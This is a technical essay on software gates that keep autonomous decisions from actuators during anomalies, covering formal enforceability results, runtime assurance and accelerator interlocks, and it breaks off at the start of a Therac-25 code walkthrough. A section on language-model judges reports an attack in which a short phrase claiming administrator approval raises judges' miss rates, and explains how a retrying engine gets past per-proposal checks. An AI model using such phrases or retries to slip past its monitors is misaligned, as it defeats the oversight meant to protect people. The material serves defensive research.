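# Keeping autonomous decisions from physical actuators while an anomaly is unresolved: what software gating can and cannot guarantee

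## What a gate between decisions and actuators is, and what it is asked to guarantee

In an autonomous machine, sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, and a program called the decision engine uses those measurements to decide what the machine should do next. Engineers may have written the engine's rules by hand or trained it on data. Actuators then act on the physical world. They include motors, valves, brakes, the control surfaces of an aircraft and the switch that lets a particle beam through. Many designs put a gate between the engine and the actuators. The gate receives each command that the engine proposes and passes it, blocks it or replaces it with another.

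The gate matters most when something has gone wrong and no one has yet determined what. A sensor may have failed, two readings may contradict each other, or the machine may have hit something. The engine may then be computing commands from incorrect information about the machine, so the gate keeps those commands from the actuators and substitutes a fallback: stopping, holding still, or following a simple backup controller.

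The robot arms in *NeoWorld-3* (2026) use a simple version of this arrangement. A control law outputs target joint angles a hundred times a second, and a set of guards then determines whether the arm moves towards them or holds its latest measured pose. The guards check the arm's deviation from its intended path, motor current, temperature, motor drive faults, the control mode, and the height of the fingertips, which may drop no more than 10 mm below the lowest point of the planned path. The control law is the decision engine, the guards are the gate, and holding the measured pose is the fallback.

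### One joint, from normal running to release

A single joint of a robot arm can have two sources of information about how hard it is pushing. A force sensor in the joint measures the twisting load, or torque. The motor's drive also measures its own current, and more current means more torque. The two do not measure the same thing. According to *Physical AI* (2026), current can be used to estimate the motor's torque, given a suitable model of the motor, but it does not directly measure the force at the fingertips, and a gearbox with losses carries different loads on its two sides.

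A model of the joint makes the readings comparable. For a joint with a spring between gearbox and load, the equation of motion that Kukreja (2023), in *Model-Based Sensor Diagnostics for Robotic Manipulators*, uses can be rearranged to

$$\tau = K_T G_r\, i - J\ddot{\theta} - B\dot{\theta}$$

where $\tau$ is the torque that the sensor should report, $i$ the motor current, $K_T$ the motor's torque per ampere, $G_r$ the gear ratio and $\theta$ the angle at the gearbox output. $J$ and $B$ stand for the gearbox's inertia and damping. Subtract one side from the other and the result should be zero.

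In practice the difference is never zero. With known weights on a lever arm, *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) found a root-mean-square error of 0.0317 newton-metres for a joint torque sensor and 0.1638 for the estimate from current. The gate therefore needs a threshold. Kukreja smooths the difference to remove momentary noise and registers an inconsistency only when the smoothed value passes a threshold tuned on data. A low threshold catches small faults but also stops the arm when nothing is wrong, while a higher threshold or heavier smoothing lets a real fault continue for longer.

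Suppose the limit is 1 newton-metre, and the force sensor sticks at 4 while the arm carries a steady load of 4. At first the stuck reading is correct and consistent with the current, so the engine keeps commanding the arm. Two seconds later the arm presses against a workpiece and the true torque climbs to 9. The current rises too, but the sensor still reads 4, and a tenth of a second after contact the smoothed difference passes the limit. The gate now sets its anomaly flag, which records that something is wrong and not yet resolved. From then on the gate discards the engine's proposals and commands the joint to hold its position.

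The mismatch shows that at least one reading is wrong or the joint has a fault, but not which. Kukreja still treats it as enough to start a fail-safe procedure. In Kukreja's simulation, a related check, which compares the torque sensor's reading with the positions on either side of the joint's spring, caught both a biased sensor and a stuck one.

The arm holds until the anomaly counts as resolved under a closing rule, after which the engine can command it again. The rule may be a timer. *Physical Atari* (2026), a platform for reinforcement learning on robots, uses a very short one: when the current in a servo motor exceeds 1,200 milliamperes, the code sets the servo's target to its present position, switches the torque off for one millisecond and switches it on again. That may well suit a servo straining against a hard stop, but it would not fix a stuck sensor. A rule that requires fresh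 evidence would fail here as well. If someone takes the workpiece away and the load falls back to 4 newton-metres, the two readings agree again even though the sensor is still stuck.

That leaves a person's decision. Universal Robots' *Protective Stop Service Note* (2020) prohibits automatic resets of the company's industrial arms, tells trained staff to find the cause of every protective stop, and requires a user to act deliberately before work resumes. The software enforces a five-second wait, but the inspection depends on whoever runs the arm. According to Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series*, the arm rejects a remote command to unlock the stop during the first five seconds and returns a reminder to inspect the cause. In the recovery sequence in Universal Robots' *Stop recovery*, one remote command closes the warning window, the next unlocks the stop,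 and the safety mode returns to normal. Programs can evidently acknowledge and reset stops by themselves, because the service note tells owners to correct any that do.

### The guarantee and its two readings

The gate is meant to guarantee that the actuator receives only fallback commands whenever an anomaly is open. An anomaly is open from the moment the abnormal condition begins until someone or something has resolved it, whether or not the gate has any record of it. This guarantee is easily confused with a weaker one, in which "open" means only that the anomaly flag is set.

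Write $A(t)$ for "the anomaly is open in the world at time $t$", $F(t)$ for "the flag is up at time $t$", $u(t)$ for the command that arrives at the actuator, and $\mathcal{B}$ for the set of fallback commands. The two readings are then

$$\text{flag reading:}\quad F(t) \Rightarrow u(t) \in \mathcal{B} \ \text{ for every } t$$

$$\text{world reading:}\quad A(t) \Rightarrow u(t) \in \mathcal{B} \ \text{ for every } t$$

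The flag reading implies the world reading if the flag is up whenever the anomaly is open ($A(t) \Rightarrow F(t)$).

The flag reading is a claim about the gate and the wiring around it, so engineers can test it and sometimes prove it mathematically. *NeoWorld-3*, for instance, ran its control loop through 16 cases, including a stall, an over-current and a drive fault, and found that the loop sent the motors exactly the same messages as an earlier version. A test like that shows what the loop puts out for given inputs, but not whether those inputs match the actual state of the arm, which the world reading depends on.

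In the stuck-sensor example the flag reading holds from beginning to end. The world reading fails for the first 2.1 seconds, and it fails again if a timer releases the arm too early. Taken literally, in fact, it fails for every anomaly that a gate detects only after it has begun, which must be nearly all of them. A realistic version allows a delay: the fallback takes over soon enough after the anomaly begins that it can still keep the machine safe. (The states from which it can do so form the machine's recoverable set.)

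Manufacturers plan for a machine's recorded state to differ from its actual state. The error list in Universal Robots' *C283 Safety system* has entries for an arm that moves in stop mode, motors that still have power during an emergency stop, and a state signal that shows a safeguard stop as inactive while the robot is in one.

### What the world reading depends on

Seven conditions have to hold before a gate can deliver what the world reading promises and before the promise is of any use.

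1. Every command to the actuator passes through the gate. Security texts call this complete mediation. The way round may be a maintenance port or a second network link, and sometimes it is the fallback itself. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, describe a filter that keeps the tool of a remotely operated humanoid at least 5 cm from the switches it must not touch. If the tool is at that limit and the operator's command still pushes inward, the arm returns to its starting pose "outside the filter", so the return has to be safe on its own account.

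2. The gate is intact. Its code, its settings and the hardware under it work as intended and nobody has altered them. Everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold makes up the trusted base. A good gate is also fail-closed, which means that a fault in it, or missing information, blocks commands. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a proposal for AI agents in high-risk work, applies this to each mandatory check: a result of "unknown" stops the action just as a failure does.

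3. The gate detects the anomaly. Comparing two sensors helps only as far as they fail separately. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that several sensors may share a clock, a processor, a power supply or a calibration procedure. They can then agree on a wrong value.

4. The closing rule is correct, so that the flag comes down only after the condition has gone. *Trust Is Not a Score* requires that there be no unresolved failure on the path to an action, and specifies that passing a failure up to a person does not clear it. A qualified reviewer has to resolve it or take responsibility on record, and even after approval the gate runs its checks afresh. Liu and colleagues' robot resumes only after recalibration and an explicit command from the operator.

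5. The check still holds when the command takes effect. Liu and colleagues build their model of the cabinets once, from the robot's head camera, before the arm starts to move. The filter then compares each command with where the cabinets were at that time. If the robot shifts its footing, the comparison can come out right on paper and wrong in the room.

6. The response comes in time. Detection, the gate's own computation and the actuator's reaction all take time, and their sum has to be shorter than the time in which the hazard becomes unrecoverable.

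7. The fallback is safe from where it starts. A safe state is one in which the machine can remain without causing harm, and stopping does not always lead to one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the cases of a robot that is balancing, holding a hot or fragile object, or supporting a person. The arm with the stuck sensor can hold its position harmlessly in free space. If it has someone's hand against the table, holding the position keeps the pressure on.

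The flag reading requires only that nothing bypasses the gate and that the gate is intact. Detection, the closing rule and the freshness of the check determine whether the flag reflects an actual unresolved anomaly. A timely response and a safe fallback have more to do with preventing harm than with blocking commands, since a machine could still hurt someone even if the gate sent only fallback commands from the first instant. Particle accelerators, an airliner, self-driving cars, a plant's emergency shutdown controller and AI agents have each tested one or more of these conditions.

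### The reference monitor

The requirement that a gate be intact and impossible to bypass comes from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined large computers that people with different security clearances wanted to share. The danger was that a legitimate user could write a program to get at secrets. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do.

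Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough that people can be sure their analysis and tests are complete, because otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold. Anderson adds that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer of the time, did not meet it. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that confinement, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyze completely.

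The requirements carry over well when the decision engine replaces the user's program and the motor replaces the file, but a refusal has different consequences. A program that cannot open a file leaves the file as it was, whereas an arm may still be moving after the gate blocks its next command, so a machine's gate needs something to send instead. Anderson's monitor also looks up permissions in a table, while a machine's gate has to evaluate a physical condition from measurements that may be wrong. Finally, Anderson assumed hardware that works properly or tolerates faults, remarking that hardware faults had generally had little effect on security. Designers of a gate for broken sensors and jammed joints cannot make that assumption about the machine around it.

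### Why learned decision engines have brought the question back

Robots increasingly take their commands from large neural networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into actions. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews the literature on what should stand between such a network and the hardware. According to Or, most existing safety methods were developed for settings where engineers could inspect the relevant state, the controller's interface and the set of safe conditions. Older safety filters expect a speed or a torque, but a neural network may instead output a plan, a list of waypoints or something like code. A high probability under the model also doesn't show that an action is safe.

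Or's central term is the silent failure. The gate authorizes an action that the true state of the world would not justify, or for which the evidence is too thin to tell, and the system keeps running as if all were well. In the first case, the gate breaches the guarantee under the world reading described above, but the flag is not raised.

Or works through the case of a warehouse robot with instructions to move to a pallet. The distance it needs in order to stop is

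$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_{\text{delay}} + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

At a speed $v$ of 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds between perception and control, braking $a$ of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the required stopping distance is 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres. If an obstacle in the line of sight cuts the reliably clear distance to 0.8 metres, the gate should block or change the command, regardless of the engine's confidence level.

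This is easy when the gate has the right number. But an out-of-date map may show the aisle as clear. The instruction itself is harmless, so a check on its wording lets it through. The low-level controller uses the same map, so it accepts the speed. Nothing in the chain tests the map, so the robot keeps driving. This seems the most important point in the review, because it applies to any gate that gets its information about the world from the same source as the engine, whether or not the engine is a neural network.

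Or's review gives the gate five possible decisions: authorize, modify, block, switch to a fallback, or escalate to a person. It also proposes counting all the unsafe proposals a gate catches and, separately, those it catches before the machine has physically committed to them. The difference is the number of correct decisions that came too late. The review concludes more broadly that none of the eleven bodies of research it covers supplies a complete gate of this kind. That is a judgement on a selected literature by the head of STATE16, a company, and the review tests no gate of its own.

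The engine's opacity may be less of an obstacle than all this suggests, at least for the flag reading. In *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026), a learned model outputs a proposed stiffness for a robot arm when it touches things. Every proposal goes through a separate shield, and only the shield's output reaches the controller. The shield treats all proposals alike, whether they come from the model, a classical controller or a random generator. It replaces stale or inconsistent proposals with a cautious setting, and when the measured force is too high, the arm holds, retreats or makes a safety stop.

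Cao and colleagues fed the shield 1,000 deliberately bad proposals. Its output never broke the rule it enforces, which limits how much energy the controller can feed into the contact. Without the part of the shield that enforces this rule, 50.5% of the trials broke it. The rule also held in all 192 simulated trials of inserting a connector, but in nearly 5% of them the arm exceeded its configured limits on force or torque. This could happen because, as the researchers note, the rule limits the exchange of energy but not the peak force.

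## What has been proved about such gates

The shield that Cao and colleagues tested limits how much energy a controller feeds into a contact. A running total is enough to show whether the next command would exceed the limit, so the shield can block that command. Many rules can't be enforced this way. For instance, a gate cannot make a robot finish its job by blocking commands, because the robot never reaches a point where it has failed for good. Computer scientists have proved which rules a gate can enforce when its information is correct. More recent theorems cover gates that estimate a machine's state from noisy measurements, where guarantees are weaker and harder to obtain.

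### Which rules a gate can enforce

Treat a run of a machine as a sequence of events $\sigma$, such as a command passing the gate, the flag going up or a clock ticking. A rule is then a set $P$ of permitted runs. The rule is a safety property if every forbidden run goes wrong at some definite point, after which no continuation can repair it:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P$$

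Here $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ events and $\tau$ is any continuation. "Never drive faster than 1.2 metres per second" is a safety property, but "every valve that opens eventually closes" is not, because a valve may still close no matter how long it has been open.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it just before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor belong to this class. The paper proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has only the history so far, so it cannot allow a bad step on the chance that a later step will make up for it, because the program might stop first. It must also reject a run after finitely many steps if it rejects it at all. Some security rules cannot be checked from a single run. For example, whether a secret influences a program's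 output depends on what the output would have been with a different secret, and no single run contains that information.

The converse of the theorem is false, since some safety properties are unenforceable too. Schneider's example is a limit on how many seconds anyone has to wait for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this limit by stopping the program, because time keeps passing.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguished events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. One of their rules forbids any login for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule because it can refuse the login. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If no delivery has occurred, the fourth clock tick after the request breaks the rule, and a monitor cannot prevent a clock tick. A rule is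 therefore enforceable only if every violation happens at a definite point and the event at that point is one the monitor can prevent.

Like Anderson, Schneider assumes that the program can neither bypass nor corrupt the monitor. A simpler mistake is to define the events too narrowly. For example, a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the event "send" covers every way of sending, including ones deep in the system.

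### Holding a command back

A monitor becomes more powerful if it can withhold an action and release it later. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed such monitors, which they call edit automata, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). Their earlier report, *Edit Automata* (2003), gives the example of a market where customers take apples and must pay for them. If a customer takes apples before paying, the monitor keeps the taking from having any effect until the payment arrives, then carries out both together.

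If every run ends, a monitor using this technique can enforce any property by withholding all actions until the history so far is permitted. For runs that never end, the enforceable properties are, apart from one corner case, those that permit a run exactly when they permit infinitely many of its prefixes. These include every safety property a monitor could sensibly enforce and many other properties. But Ligatti and colleagues also proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it must pass on each permitted action before handling the next, at least when the program may attempt any sequence of actions.

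A machine's gate mostly has to work in that lockstep way. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then take the email back, and an action may have a different effect if it comes later. Software agents can delay some actions. The gate in *Stop Means Stop* (2026) holds an email until someone approves it, meanwhile letting a database query in another branch go ahead. But a steering correction delayed by two seconds is effectively a different command.

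*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves the corresponding theorem for gates in front of irreversible actions. The paper is about AI agents that send emails and transfer money, but a motor command is irreversible in the same sense. The gate must be sound, meaning it lets through no run that breaks the rule, and transparent, meaning it never alters a run that obeys the rule. Ray proved that a gate can be both if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute, from the history so far, whether the next action would break the rule.

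If the rule is a safety property, the gate can enforce it by blocking any action after which no continuation would be permitted. For the other half of the proof, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden endless run whose every finite beginning could still be continued into a permitted run. If the engine proposes this run one action at a time, the actions proposed so far always match the start of some permitted run, so a transparent gate has to let each one pass. The gate therefore lets the whole forbidden run pass, which means it is not sound.

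Ray's counterexample is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate must decide on the payment immediately. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run in which the confirmation would have come. If it lets the payment through and no confirmation ever comes, it has allowed a violation it cannot undo. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but a gate in front of an irreversible action cannot. Ray also showed that letting the gate replace one action with another or decide at random doesn't enlarge the set of rules it can enforce. Passing the decision to a person doesn't enlarge it either, though Ray models only a person who always returns a permissible action.

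A designer can still avoid the difficulty by giving up transparency. A gate that blocks every payment that lacks prior confirmation enforces a stricter rule, and Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the looser one too. In the extreme case, the gate blocks everything.

Ray's theorem has two limits that matter for machines. It assumes that the gate's yes-or-no inputs, such as "this email contains personal data", are correct, and that somebody has already written the rule properly. Ray also showed that in a sufficiently rich rule language, no program can always determine whether a set of rules could ever block anything. A language is this rich once it has two counters that can go up and down and that the rules can test for zero. For a simpler language that covers spending caps and revoked permissions, a program can always determine whether the rules could block anything.

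### The flag rule

The flag reading of the guarantee passes these tests. Let $F_k$ be the state of the flag at step $k$ and $u_k$ the command that the gate sends on. A run breaks the rule exactly when

$$F_k = 1 \ \text{ and } \ u_k \notin \mathcal{B} \quad \text{for some } k$$

"Only fallback commands while the flag is set" is a safety property, because once any other command has been sent with the flag up, no later step can undo the violation. The gate can enforce this rule because the event that breaks it is a command, which the gate controls. Before sending anything, the gate checks the flag, and if the flag is up, it sends a fallback command. The gate is also transparent, because it passes every command unchanged when the flag is down. Basin and colleagues' login rule follows the same logic, with a failed login raising the flag and a timer clearing it after three time units.

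The result does not cover slightly different rules, such as a requirement that the arm be at rest half a second after the flag goes up. If the arm is still moving at that point, the rule is broken even if the gate has sent only stop commands. To prevent this, engineers need a model of how the arm slows down, and the gate has to intervene early enough. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) combines rules about events with a model of continuous motion. Its method works out at run time which states the system can reach, and suppresses, delays or inserts events to keep it safe. The test case is an adaptive cruise control.

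Or suppose the rule is that no engine command may still be moving the arm while the flag is up. An outside alarm that raises the flag mid-movement breaks this rule immediately, and the gate cannot block the alarm. (Work on approval pauses in AI agents includes a separate theorem about checks that later events make out of date.) The rule that every flag must eventually come down is not a safety property, and a gate that freezes the arm forever after a false alarm still satisfies the flag reading.

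Computers can now check proofs of this kind for working code. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a safety monitor for robots that work alongside people, with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The proofs establish that every action the monitor selects complies with its safety policy and is the least restrictive one the policy permits. They take the assessed risk as given, so a wrong assessment would lead the monitor to select the wrong action even though the proofs hold. Other researchers have built enforcers for industrial controllers on the assumption that the control computer is already hacked.

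The world reading has the same logical form, with the open anomaly $A(t)$ in place of the flag, so it is also a safety property. Ray's theorem would apply to a gate that had a correct yes-or-no input for $A(t)$, but real machines provide only measurements from which a gate can estimate their condition.

### What happens when the engine can try again

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, start from there. Their "generator" is the decision engine, and they look for guarantees that hold whatever engine sits behind the gate. An action counts as viable in a given state if it keeps the machine within its safety requirements and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards. (In other words, the machine stays in its recoverable set.) Before each decision, the gate uses its noisy measurements to compute a set $\widehat{A}_t$ of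 actions that it is prepared to admit. If the engine proposes $g_t$, the machine executes

$$a_t = \begin{cases} g_t & \text{if } g_t \in \widehat{A}_t \\ \text{the fallback} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Wan and colleagues call this the no-bypass assumption. It includes the condition that the engine has no other channel to the actuator. The set also must not depend on anything the engine supplies except what is already in the gate's record of past actions and observations.

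Many gates don't compute a set. They test each proposal separately, with a test that wrongly admits a bad action at most, say, 5% of the time. That sounds like a 5% risk, but a modern engine rarely stops at one proposal. If the gate rejects the first, the engine submits another, and the machine executes whichever gets through. Suppose that all the candidates are bad and that the errors of the tests are independent. With a false-admission rate $\alpha$ per candidate, the chance that at least one bad action gets through in $k$ tries is

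$$1 - (1-\alpha)^k$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$ this comes to 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. Even an engine that isn't malicious can reach these probabilities if it keeps submitting sufficiently varied proposals.

The figures of 0.40 and 0.92 assume that the tests fail independently. If they all fail together, for example because they rely on the same faulty reading, retrying adds nothing and the risk stays at 5%. If their failures never coincide, the risk is $k\alpha$ and reaches certainty at 20 tries. A 5% rate per candidate therefore does not guarantee a 5% rate for an engine that can retry. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robot behaviour, reaches a similar conclusion about learned scores. When a search generates the candidates, one rare region where the score is wrong is enough to make the score unusable as a gate.

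Wan and colleagues solve this by controlling the error of the whole set. Let $B_t$ be the event that the set $\widehat{A}_t$ contains at least one nonviable action. If the probability of $B_t$ is at most 5%, the engine can retry any number of times, because in at least 95% of cases the set contains no nonviable action to select.

They proved that the probability of $B_t$, the event that the set contains a nonviable action, is the smallest bound on the risk that holds for every engine. The machine can execute a nonviable proposal only if the proposal is in the set, which means $B_t$ has occurred, so the risk is never greater than the probability of $B_t$. To show that it can be that great, they consider the worst possible engine, which has access to the machine's true state and to the set, and proposes a nonviable action whenever the set contains one. Its rate of nonviable actions equals the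 probability of $B_t$, so no smaller bound holds for all engines.

A gate can bring the error of a set of 50 candidates down to 5% by tightening the individual tests, but without any assumption about how the errors are related, it would have to run each test at 0.1%. A test that strict also rejects more good actions.

Wan and colleagues prove that certifying the whole set is necessary and sufficient for keeping nonviable proposals out, whatever the engine. They note that it isn't necessary for safety, because a nonviable action merely lacks a certificate and may do no harm.

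A gate loses this guarantee if, for example, it skips its check whenever the engine reports high confidence, because an engine that always reports high confidence would never be checked. A gate can safely use the engine's suggestions to narrow a set of actions it has already certified, because removing actions from the set cannot add a bad one.

### A bound on harm over a whole run

A result for one decision is not much use by itself, so Wan and colleagues extend it to a run of $T$ decisions. Let $\bar\alpha_t$ be an upper limit on the probability of $B_t$ that holds whatever has happened before. Let $\eta$, the design risk, be the probability that the engineers' safety argument for the fallback and for the definition of viability fails during the run.

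Consider a run in which none of this goes wrong. At every step the machine executes either a viable proposal or a fallback that works, and so it never breaks its safety requirements. Harm therefore requires that the design argument fails or that at least one of the sets contains a nonviable action. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

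$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\alpha_t + \eta$$

With 10,000 decisions at a risk of one in a million each and a design risk of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0101. This bound holds even if the failures are not independent. It also does not depend on the engine, so a company can retrain or replace the engine, even in the middle of a run, without redoing the safety argument, though a worse engine makes the fallback take over more often.

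The bound of 0.0101 covers 10,000 decisions, which take only 100 seconds at the rate used in *NeoWorld-3*, where the robot arms receive a hundred target positions a second. After an hour the bound is about 0.36, and after less than three hours it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The actual risk may be far lower, but one in a million per decision is too loose for a machine that decides this often.

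Wan and colleagues offer a version that does not grow with the number of decisions. The gate maintains a set of states that the machine might be in, built so that the true state stays inside it for the entire run with probability at least $1-\Gamma$. At each step it admits only actions that are viable in every state in the set, and it determines this by fixed computation with no statistical test of individual actions. The bound then shrinks to

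$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \Gamma + \eta$$

All the statistical risk is now in the estimate of the machine's state. This looks like the most useful design advice in the paper, though it shifts the difficulty to whoever has to build the set of possible states. A common mistake is to combine separate 95% ranges for each quantity. With 13 independent quantities, the chance that all of them lie within their ranges is only 51%. The set must also remain valid whatever the engine does, and Wan and colleagues concede that the best-known statistical methods need further assumptions to cover a hidden state that changes.

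The term $\eta$ in the theorem covers a great deal, including whether the fallback is safe in every state in which the gate may use it. Wan and colleagues do not address how to calculate $\eta$ or the set of viable actions. Their result also applies only to a single gate, and they expect that several gates on separate channels would need new bookkeeping. If the engine can write directly to the actuator with probability $p$, the risk is at least $p$ times the rate at which the engine issues harmful commands, and the theorem does not limit that rate.

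### When two states give the same readings

It may be impossible to find a set of actions that is both reliably safe and useful. Wan and colleagues' other theorem gives the limit. Take an action that is viable in state $x$ but not in state $x'$, and define three quantities:

- $\bar\alpha$ is the permitted risk, the highest acceptable probability that the certified set contains a nonviable action when the machine is in $x'$.
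- $\beta$ is the rate of needless refusal, the probability that the gate refuses the action when the machine is in $x$ and the action would be fine.
- $\delta$ is the distinguishability of the two states, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event in the gate's data. It is 0 if the data look the same in both states and 1 if the data always tell them apart.

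Then, for every possible gate,

$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \;\ge\; 1$$

The proof works as follows when the distinguishability is 0.1 and the permitted risk is 0.01. In $x'$, the gate may admit the action at most 1% of the time. In $x$, where it should admit the action, its data are almost the same, so it can admit the action at most 10 percentage points more often, or 11% of the time. It must therefore refuse at least 89% of the time in $x$.

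For the arm with the stuck force sensor, the distinguishability is 0 as long as the load stays at 4 newton-metres, because a healthy sensor and one stuck at 4 give identical readings. A command to press on a workpiece until the sensor reads 6 is safe with the healthy sensor but dangerous with the stuck one. If the gate may let this command through at most 1% of the time when the sensor is stuck, it must also refuse the command at least 99% of the time when the sensor is healthy.

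Better data can help. A gentle test push would expose the stuck sensor, just as contact with the workpiece did. The theorem allows for this, since a designer can take $\delta$ to be the distinguishability under the best available way of probing the machine. Merely collecting more of the same data helps slowly. For measurements with independent Gaussian noise that depend linearly on the state, Wan and colleagues derive

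$$\delta \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{T}}{2}\, s$$

where $T$ is now the number of measurements and $s$ is the largest difference that any probe can produce between the two states in one measurement, in units of the noise. If $s$ is 0.02, a hundred measurements give a distinguishability of at most 0.1. If no probe produces any difference, the distinguishability stays at 0 forever.

A machine with imperfect sensors can still be safe. Engineers may be able to exclude the dangerous state in advance, for example with a design in which the sensor cannot stick. The gate can also allow only actions that are safe in both states, such as moving with a low limit on motor current. If there are no such actions, it can switch to the fallback. But the theorem shows that the gate cannot determine at run time which state the machine is in if its data don't distinguish the two.

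The same arithmetic applies to the closing rule. If the data look much the same whether or not the fault has gone, a gate that lowers the flag by itself must either release the arm too early in some cases or hold it needlessly in many others. This is a good argument for Universal Robots' requirement that trained staff find the cause of every protective stop, because someone who opens up the joint has evidence that is missing from the gate's data.

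### Fallible judges and attackers

Some rules depend on a judgement that no simple sensor can supply. Ray considers gates in which a judge, typically a language model, scores each proposed action and the gate blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A low threshold blocks many harmless actions (false blocks), and a high one lets violations through (misses). Ray shows that for every miss rate there is a minimum rate of false blocks that no rule or combination of judges can beat using the same information. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. Wan and colleagues' inequality is closely related, since both results hold because a test cannot distinguish cases that look the same in the data.

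Ray measured how often such gates block harmless instructions, using 23 judges and 132 short instructions, of which 97 were ordinary tasks and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant. Ray set each judge's threshold from half of the known violations, using a calibration method that guarantees the average miss rate will not exceed a target. At a target of 5%, every judge's threshold blocked everything, mostly because the sample was small. The method cannot certify a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$ from $n$ known violations, so a 5% target needs at least 19, which is more than half of 35. At a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

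These figures are for fixed instructions, but in practice a block changes what the engine proposes next. Ray proved that records of an agent running without a gate cannot, in general, determine how it will perform with one. Ray also ran a small agent through 949 episodes with and without a gate. The gate, a judge with 3 billion parameters, cut the number of successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the agent's success at its tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison over 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Larger models may well do better, but the theorem doesn't depend on the judge's size.

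The calibration gives a guarantee for a whole episode. If an episode has $H$ steps and the acceptable risk of a violation is $r$, Ray sets the threshold so that the judge misses at most a fraction $r/H$ of violations at each step. These fractions add up to at most $r$ over the episode. For 20 steps and a risk of 10%, the judge may miss at most 0.5% of violations at each step. The guarantee holds only if the violations in the calibration data are statistically similar to those that later reach the gate.

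An attacker can break that condition without changing the action at all. It is enough to change the text that the judge reads about the action. If this raises the miss rate by at most $m$ per step, the guarantee weakens to

$$P(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \min\{1,\; r + H m\}$$

In the example, a rise of one percentage point lifts the bound from 10% to 30%. Ray inserted a 16-token phrase claiming an administrator's prior approval, and the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test. Ray measured this at one fixed threshold, so the result doesn't show that every calibrated gate would fail. For a machine, the counterpart would be altering the sensor readings but not the machine itself.

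Ray's repair is to calibrate to a stricter target, $r/H - m$. This requires a proven upper limit on $m$, which in the example would have to be below half a percentage point. Attack experiments cannot provide such a limit, because they only show the minimum size of the effect.

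## Two particle accelerators: a software check and a hardware permit

The theorems about gates assume that the check runs before every command and that the rest of the machine cannot interfere with it. Neither assumption held for the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 26.7 km ring in which the physics laboratory CERN collides protons, has a gate with a far better record. Both gates must keep the beam off while something in the machine is inconsistent.

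### The interlocks that the Therac-25 left out

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam, which magnets swept across the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter spread evenly. The filter absorbed so much of the X-ray beam that this mode needed about 100 times the current used for electron treatment, according to *Medical Devices*, a book appendix on the accidents. A turntable carried the equipment for both modes. It also had a third position, called field light, with a mirror that helped the operator line up the patient. If the machine produced the high-current beam meant for X-rays with the turntable in the wrong position, the beam reached the patient without being spread or weakened.

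The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped to build two earlier models around accelerators that could run without a computer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the second model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that blocked it if the equipment was out of place. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and decided not to duplicate all the hardware. One programmer wrote the software over several years. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and, without justification, assigned the event "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion.

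### A check that disappeared on every 256th pass

On 17 January 1987, a patient at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State was due to receive 86 rads, made up of two film exposures of 4 and 3 rads and a treatment of 79. After the films, the operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back. The console displayed "beam ready". The operator switched the beam on, the machine paused after 5 or 6 seconds, and the operator pressed a key to continue, but it paused again. The console still showed only the 7 rads from the films, but AECL's later measurements suggest that each attempt had delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications of the overdose.

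Leveson and Turner traced the sequence through the code:

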